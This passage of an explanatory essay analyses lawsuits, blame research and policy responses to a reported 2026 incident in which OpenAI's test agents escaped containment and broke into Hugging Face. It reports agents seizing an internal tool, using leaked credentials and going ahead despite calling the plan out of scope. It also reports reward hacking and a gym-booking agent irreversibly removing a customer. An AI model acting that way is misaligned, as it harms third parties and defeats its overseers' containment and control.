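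The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They feared that courts would use it to exclude any evidence about what an AI system had done, including evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or somebody else's fault. Legislators responded in September 2025 with amendments clarifying which defenses and evidence remain available, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316*. The final text still allows other affirmative defenses and evidence about causation, foreseeability, or other people's share of the fault.

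Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls what remains "narrow but targeted". The section removes a defense without creating a new kind of liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims.

OpenAI might also argue that the section doesn't apply, because it concerns harm "to the plaintiff" and the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST. LASST would presumably reply that the hours it diverted are also a harm.

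### Who has to know

One element LASST must prove is that the act was done "knowingly". The agents chose to attack Hugging Face, and nobody has produced evidence that anyone at OpenAI told them to. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST addresses this by alleging both that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

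To support the first allegation, LASST quotes METR's finding that some agents recognised their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", and an agent that called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". This is fairly good evidence that some agents knew their conduct was out of scope. The legal difficulty is attributing that knowledge to OpenAI.

If the agents had been employees, a court could treat what they knew as what the company knew. But "agent" means different things in computing and in law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, explains that a computer program cannot be a legal agent. It is an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions in ways nobody anticipated. This helps LASST show that the access was OpenAI's act, but makes it harder to show that the company knew, because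 the rule that attributes employees' knowledge to a company does not cover instruments. A judge who accepted the first allegation would be extending to software a rule made for human agents, much as Ayres and Balkin would like to do with standards of conduct.

The second allegation needs no new legal doctrine but requires more evidence about OpenAI's staff. According to the complaint, as set out in *Bot Mutiny*, agents reached the internet by 26 May through Artifactory, an internal software tool, and took administrator control of the tool on 26 June. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later, still without the classifiers that its public products use to stop high-risk cyber activity. The agents quickly set up a new message board, and by 10 July they were using leaked credentials to request access to private datasets on Hugging Face. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was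 Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the claim that OpenAI knew its agents were "running amok".

If this account is right, staff who restarted the tests probably knew that agents had escaped confinement once, but they may not have known that the agents were entering another company's computers. In a 2011 federal patent case, the US Supreme Court defined wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it, and said that recklessness is not enough. A California court need not apply that definition to a state statute. If it does, LASST will need evidence such as a message in which an employee suspects an outside attack and decides not to investigate. Restarting a dangerous test with the safeguards off looks more like recklessness.

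A plaintiff bringing the claim about malicious code need not prove lack of permission, according to Justia's *CACI No. 1812. Comprehensive Computer Data and Access Fraud Act*, a model jury instruction. But LASST would have to persuade the court that OpenAI itself introduced the code its agents uploaded, because the offence covers someone who "knowingly introduces" a contaminant and, unlike the access offence, does not mention causing one to be introduced.

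LASST has a fallback argument, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unfair practices as well as unlawful ones. LASST argues that OpenAI unfairly makes other people bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions, including disabling safeguards and giving agents tasks they could not solve as intended. This claim does not require that anyone knew about the attack.

LASST wants a judge to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. If the agents attacked another company without any employee knowing, OpenAI could argue that it had not broken the order. LASST also requests a broader ban on unfair practices, which might therefore do more to prevent another attack.

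### California's own suit

On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in the same court on a different legal theory. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of misleading users and the public about its testing, in breach of the Unfair Competition Law. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as public safety. The state wants an injunction, an order for OpenAI to stop the harm, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation.

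Bonta also uses the word "knowingly", but about something much easier to prove. In the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI certainly knew it was testing the models, and it chose the safeguards. The state still has to show that the company understood the danger, or should have. In a lawsuit by California cities and counties over lead paint, an appeals court in 2017 based the manufacturers' liability for public nuisance on their promoting the paint while knowing it was hazardous.

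The dispute is therefore likely to center on what OpenAI could foresee before July. According to *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026), the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. These incidents help the state's case only to the extent that OpenAI knew of them before the attack. For example, agents attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages, in May. The public learned of this only after July, but the relevant date is when OpenAI learned of it. In August, OpenAI conceded that, without sufficient safeguards, its models could exploit weaknesses "across multiple computer systems", but it said so after the attack. The June takeover of Artifactory is better evidence, since OpenAI responded to it before the attack.

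OpenAI did not publicly dispute the danger in its reply. Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face*, reports Pusateri's view that the state was singling out the company over challenges that other major AI firms also face. Pusateri also described "an extensive and transparent effort" to address misaligned behavior since the attack. Bonta doubts that the effort was transparent. He says the company answered his September subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. In a newsletter on 22 November, quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags".

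The reply about other firms could help or hurt OpenAI. If every major developer has trouble containing its agents, OpenAI can argue that it was no more careless than the others. But a widespread problem is also foreseeable, and courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. News outlets had reported no ruling in either case by early December 2026.

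## How the choice of words affects blame and policy

A reporter covering the Hugging Face break-in can call it a hack, an intrusion or an incident, and can write that OpenAI did it or that an AI did. People who complain about the coverage mostly object to making the AI the subject of the sentence, because they think this takes blame off the company. Researchers have tested that idea several times, with mixed results. None of the experiments discussed here compared "hack" with a milder word, so they provide only indirect evidence about how using "hack" affects blame.

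### Describing an AI as an agent or a tool

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait made with a machine learning program for $432,500. Christie's said an algorithm had created the picture, although a Paris art collective had chosen and printed the image, apparently adapting code that a 19-year-old programmer had put online. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with about 320 people based on the sale. Some participants read about an artist who used an AI tool, and others read about an AI artist that acted on its own. In each story, the art either earned money or led to a fine for breaking copyright law.

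Participants who read about an AI artist gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist who used the system. The test statistics imply modest differences of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and somewhat larger differences when participants divided up the money. In the gym case, a similar shift would reduce Bird's share of the blame and increase that of Anthropic or the makers of OpenClaw. OpenAI both built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the experiment doesn't show whether agent language would reduce its share.

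Epstein and colleagues also point out that their two stories differed in more than wording. The AI artist both sounded more human and acted more independently, and either difference could explain the result.

In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose bad medical advice put several people in hospital and killed one. The story had two versions, with the same events in both. In one, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I.", and the company that made Dr. A.I. featured more prominently. The students then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, from 1 to 100.

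The paper concludes that agent wording made students hold the company less responsible, and made those with little experience of AI hold the AI more responsible. The average ratings don't show this. The company's average was 72 with the agent wording and 69 with the tool wording, and the AI's was about 50 with both. The effects come from a statistical model that uses the order of the ratings and lets the effect of wording vary with experience, so its main estimate for wording may not describe the average student. Many ratings were bunched at 0, 50 or 100, which is a good reason not to rely on averages alone, but an effect that appears only in the model is weak support for the paper's warning that agent language is dangerous.

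A larger study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), found that wording had almost no effect. It analysed responses from 815 Americans, most of whom read articles about language models or recommendation systems. One version of an article said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by how responsible they were for various harms.

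Human-like wording had little or no effect on these rankings or on nearly all the other opinions in the survey. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if wording matters with how probable they are if it doesn't, so they could find evidence of little or no effect rather than just fail to detect one. After reading alarming articles about the dangers of AI, a separate group of 97 people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing, so one reading session can change people's minds. But the articles hardly changed how responsible the group thought developers were.

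The two studies can both be right because they tested different things. Hou and colleagues changed how articles described AI in general and then asked about unrelated harms, while Petersen and Almor changed the description of the harm itself, which is closer to what a headline about a break-in does.

### Blame for an AI that breaks the rules

Blame seems to depend more on what the AI did than on the words used to describe it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave people a story much like Bird's, but with higher stakes. A user tells an AI to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants in one experiment rated the AI's blame at 74 and the user's at 50. When the user had ordered the hacking, the AI's score fell to 47 and the user's rose to 87.

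In a further experiment, the story included a developer that had skipped security tests. Participants judged the developer a major cause of the losses and rated the user lower than before, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. They rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame the AI heavily without blaming the developer less. However, the story told them about the skipped tests. A news report that leaves this out gives readers less reason to blame the developer, whatever it calls the AI.

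A jury dividing fault has less freedom, because the shares must add up to 100%. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors for cases involving generative AI, such as one in which a system deleted a business's data. Of the 190 who passed a check on both of their cases, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system.

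One juror first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In the second round, the victim got 25%, the user 45% and the company 30%, so the AI's share and some of the company's had gone to the victim and the user. In 71 of the 97 divisions of fault that had given the AI a share, the company did not take on all of that share. Expecting it to do so is a demanding standard, since a juror might reasonably increase everyone's share in proportion. But even compared with a proportional increase, the victim or user got more and the company less in 26 of the 95 cases where the comparison was possible. Some of these jurors may simply have changed their minds on a second look.

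Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the wording, so their results don't show that agent language makes jurors blame an AI. Jurors who credited everyday AI systems with more of a mind also didn't blame the AI much more than others did (the correlations were 0.11 and 0.12). Some people will probably blame the machine even if nobody describes it in human terms, and the victim, who in the gym case could be the person who lost the place, may be worse off as a result.

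### One word in a story about crime

The best-known evidence that a single word can affect policy preferences comes from a study about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a report on rising crime in a fictional city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. When asked what the city should do, 74% of those who read about a beast favored enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The others favored social reform, such as better schools.

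The gap was about the same size in a second experiment, in which the reports differed only in whether they used the word "beast" or "virus". Hardly anybody noticed the metaphor's influence. When asked which part of the report had mattered most, only 3% of the students in the first experiment named the metaphor, and most of the others named the statistics. If "hack" affects people in the same way, asking legislators whether the word swayed them would not reveal much.

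In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), participants chose from a list of policies, and the metaphor again affected their choices. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reported four experiments that used the same list and added a neutral version in which crime was a "problem". None found an effect of the metaphor. The first three had about 250 people each and might have missed a small effect, so the fourth had 1,026. There, people who read about a beast put slightly fewer enforcement policies in their top two than people who read about a virus. In the two experiments that measured opinions beforehand, reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, whatever the metaphor.

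The original researchers disputed this failed replication. Both teams had counted neighborhood watch programs, one of the policies on the list, as enforcement. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015), new participants rated these programs as closer to social reform. After reclassifying that answer, the researchers found an effect of the metaphor in the data from the fourth experiment. Reclassifying an answer after somebody else's null result is suspect, even with ratings to justify it. A new experiment with 521 people is more persuasive, because it dropped the disputed option and still found the effect. If the effect is real, it is probably small and depends on how researchers ask the question.

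This probably doesn't apply to "hack". "Beast" and "virus" are metaphors that each suggest a remedy, since people hunt beasts and prevent infections, whereas "hack", in its narrow sense, is a literal description. Replacing it with "modify" also removes the information that nobody gave permission, so readers who reacted differently might be responding to the missing fact rather than to the word's tone.

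A better test would give everyone the same account of a break-in, including the lack of permission, but vary the verb and its subject separately. Some people would read "hacked" a company and others "accessed" the company's computers. Within each group, half would read that OpenAI did it and half that an AI agent did. Participants would then say whom they blamed and what they wanted legislators to do.

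### The charge that agent language protects companies

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks talk of machines going rogue distracts from OpenAI's failure to follow basic engineering practices. She called it "a convenient framing" for the company to suggest that its models have autonomy or intent, which she thinks they lack. In her view, this framing lets the company "absolve themselves of any responsibility" and make its products look unstoppable.

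Others have made similar complaints. The Verge's *The rise of AI 'civilizations' and the fall of corporate responsibility* contrasts two descriptions of the attack on Hugging Face. In one, OpenAI was the attacker, having lost control of its own tools, and in the other it was a succession of AI "civilizations". The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies might evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". It also warns that people might demand punishment for a "rogue" chatbot and forget whoever was in charge of it.

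Khlaaf argues that the models have no intent, which philosophers dispute, and that talk of intent excuses the company. Neither claim depends on the other. But employees have intentions, and employers are still liable for much of what their employees do at work. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury gave an employee 19% of the fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% put the employer past the threshold at which it could have to pay all the damages. If courts treated an AI agent in the same way, calling it an agent would increase what the company has to pay. American agency law currently treats software as an instrument, so a plaintiff could not count on courts doing this.

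Milder words can also hide a danger. If the public hears only that OpenAI misconfigured a test environment, it may conclude that a better environment would solve the problem. But some agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and went ahead anyway. People need to know about both failures, because fixing the environment would not make the agents more likely to respect a limit.

The word "hack" can even increase the blame on a company. The nonprofit suing OpenAI over the attack quotes an agent that called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking" to argue that the access was knowing and unauthorised. A phrase like "unexpected model behavior" would have helped its case much less. California has also barred the defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, so a company gains little in a civil case there by emphasising its agents' independence.

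Khlaaf is right that stories about rogue machines can draw attention away from a company's decisions, but there is little evidence that readers then forgive the company. Even when the wording made the AI the agent, the students in Petersen and Almor's experiment held the company more responsible than the AI or the patients. The risk seems greatest when a story leaves out what the company did. A writer can include that and still use the word "hack", as in "OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face after OpenAI turned off safeguards".

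### The same events in different words

*The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) collects reactions to the Hugging Face break-in from the companies and from security specialists. The table lists three of these reactions alongside descriptions of the gym case.

| Description | Event | Who acts | Lack of permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC: "AI agent hacks gym" | Gym | The agent | Implied by "hacks" |
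| Cyber Daily: "accidentally hacks gym" | Gym | Bird | Implied by "hacks" |
| ASD: "unapproved modifications" | Gym | The agent | Stated |
| OpenAI: "unprecedented cyber incident" | Hugging Face | Nobody | Not mentioned |
| Hugging Face: "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" | Hugging Face | The agents | Not mentioned |
| Dan Guido, of the security company Trail of Bits: "a containment failure with the safeties turned off" | Hugging Face | Nobody, though the failure is OpenAI's | Not mentioned |

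The BBC and Cyber Daily headlines used the same verb for the same event but gave it different subjects. One would lead readers to blame the software, while the other might lead them to think Bird had broken into something by mistake.

The phrase from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is less dramatic than "hacks" and in one way more exact, because it describes a change to data that nobody had approved. But when ASD explains what was wrong with removing the other customer, the only missing approval it mentions is the user's, although the gym and the person on the waitlist had not agreed either. ASD adds that the agent could not reverse the removal, and links the case to "specification gaming", in which an agent takes a shortcut that conflicts with its user's intention.

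ASD used calm wording in its notice but still treated the case as a security problem. It warned online services that agents might find and exploit vulnerabilities "at speed and scale", and told software developers to scan their products for flaws. It told individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. The notice has no advice specifically for the companies that make agents or the models behind them. An official text can therefore leave out the AI company's role even when it doesn't describe the AI as a rogue machine.

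OpenAI's vocabulary varied with the point it was making. "Unprecedented cyber incident" conveys how serious the event was without attributing it to anyone. Of the later terms, "reward hacking" describes the cause, and "unintended" indicates that the company didn't plan it. All three descriptions can be true at once, but none conveys the lack of permission that "hack" would.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and the "rogue" story

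OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The next day two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. "Powerful AI systems can go rogue," Lieu said. According to Klonick, the bill would cover models that took at least $100 million worth of computing to train, at companies with $500 million in AI revenue. The companies would have to report safety incidents and be technically able to shut down, slow or suspend their systems. Penalties could reach $20 million a day.

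OpenAI described models so capable and persistent that they got out of a test environment in pursuit of a goal. Klonick, a law professor, argues that this story leads legislators to the wrong remedy. She says a kill switch is meant for a machine that is too powerful, whereas OpenAI had disabled its own safeguards and misconfigured its containment. She doesn't accuse OpenAI of staging the break-in, but she thinks its apology was also an advertisement. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for warnings about a technology that accept its makers' grandest claims.

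She would prefer mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of testing, security standards for tests inside the labs, and liability for harm to third parties. She thinks choosing well is urgent because rules are hard to remove once companies have built their compliance around them. Her example is website cookie notices, which survive although they achieve little. The lawyer Matthew Butterick has a similar complaint in *Big AI to humanity* (2026), where he argues that science fiction scenarios don't point toward realistic policy, though he finds it plausible that an AI would hack its way out of a container.

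The timeline of the attack supports Klonick's view of the kill switch. According to the nonprofit's complaint, OpenAI had paused the tests earlier in July, so it could already interrupt its agents. But it did not connect the agents to the intrusion until after Hugging Face had disclosed it, and a company can't use a kill switch to stop an attack it hasn't noticed. A kill switch would be more useful if a company knew about an attack and had trouble stopping it.

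But her contrast between the two approaches is too sharp. The Kill Switch Act would require incident reports, the first item on her own list, so a story about rogue machines evidently did not stop legislators from proposing an ordinary remedy as well. She was also writing on 29 July, before investigators had published what the agents wrote about going out of scope. Audits and security standards would make it harder for such agents to get out, but would do less about their readiness to attack once they were out.

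The bill very probably took longer than a day to prepare, since it has revenue thresholds, technical duties and sponsors from both parties, so its date does not prove that the wording worked. OpenAI's announcement may well have determined when Lieu and Moran unveiled the bill, and Lieu's remark shows that he found "rogue" useful for promoting it, but neither shows that the word affected the bill's contents. The event itself was alarming, and legislators might have reacted the same way to a headline about a containment failure.

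Better evidence would include drafts from before and after the announcement, or messages in which staff explain why they chose one remedy over another. Researchers could also send legislators' offices different descriptions of the same incident and compare the policies each office favors. Klonick notes that the Trump administration used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public. The government was therefore willing to shut off AI models before the Hugging Face break-in became known.

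### Rules that do not depend on motive

Another proposal in Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, comes closer to Klonick's preferred remedies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the final text matches that description, a victim such as Hugging Face would not have to prove that anyone at the developer knew about the attack, which is one of the hardest things to prove in the nonprofit's suit against OpenAI. A court would also not have to decide whether the agents had intentions of their own. The draft appeared after months of investigations and lawsuits, so its use of "unintended" is no better evidence that word choice affects policy than Lieu's use of "rogue".

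Some existing duties apply regardless of the intruder's motive. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the "accidental or unlawful" loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised access or disclosure. The organisation responsible for the data must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. It has to assess what happened to the data, and it may have to report before it knows who was responsible. Similarly, Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before OpenAI had admitted that its models were behind it.

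Breach notification laws mostly put the duty to notify on whoever holds the data, not on whoever got in, so they would not have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had escaped confinement. Rules written for AI might not have helped either. Klonick points out that most existing and proposed ones don't cover models a company uses only internally. Breach notification laws also have thresholds. Australia's applies only if serious harm is likely, so a lost place in a pilates class would not qualify, whether or not anyone called it a hack.

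California's breach law has a good-faith exception, but it covers only a company's own employee or agent who acquires data for the company's purposes. An outside AI agent with harmless aims would not qualify. The law requires notice when an "unauthorized person" has acquired certain personal information. To avoid giving notice, a company might argue that an AI agent is not a person, but a court would probably find that whoever ran the agent had acquired the data.
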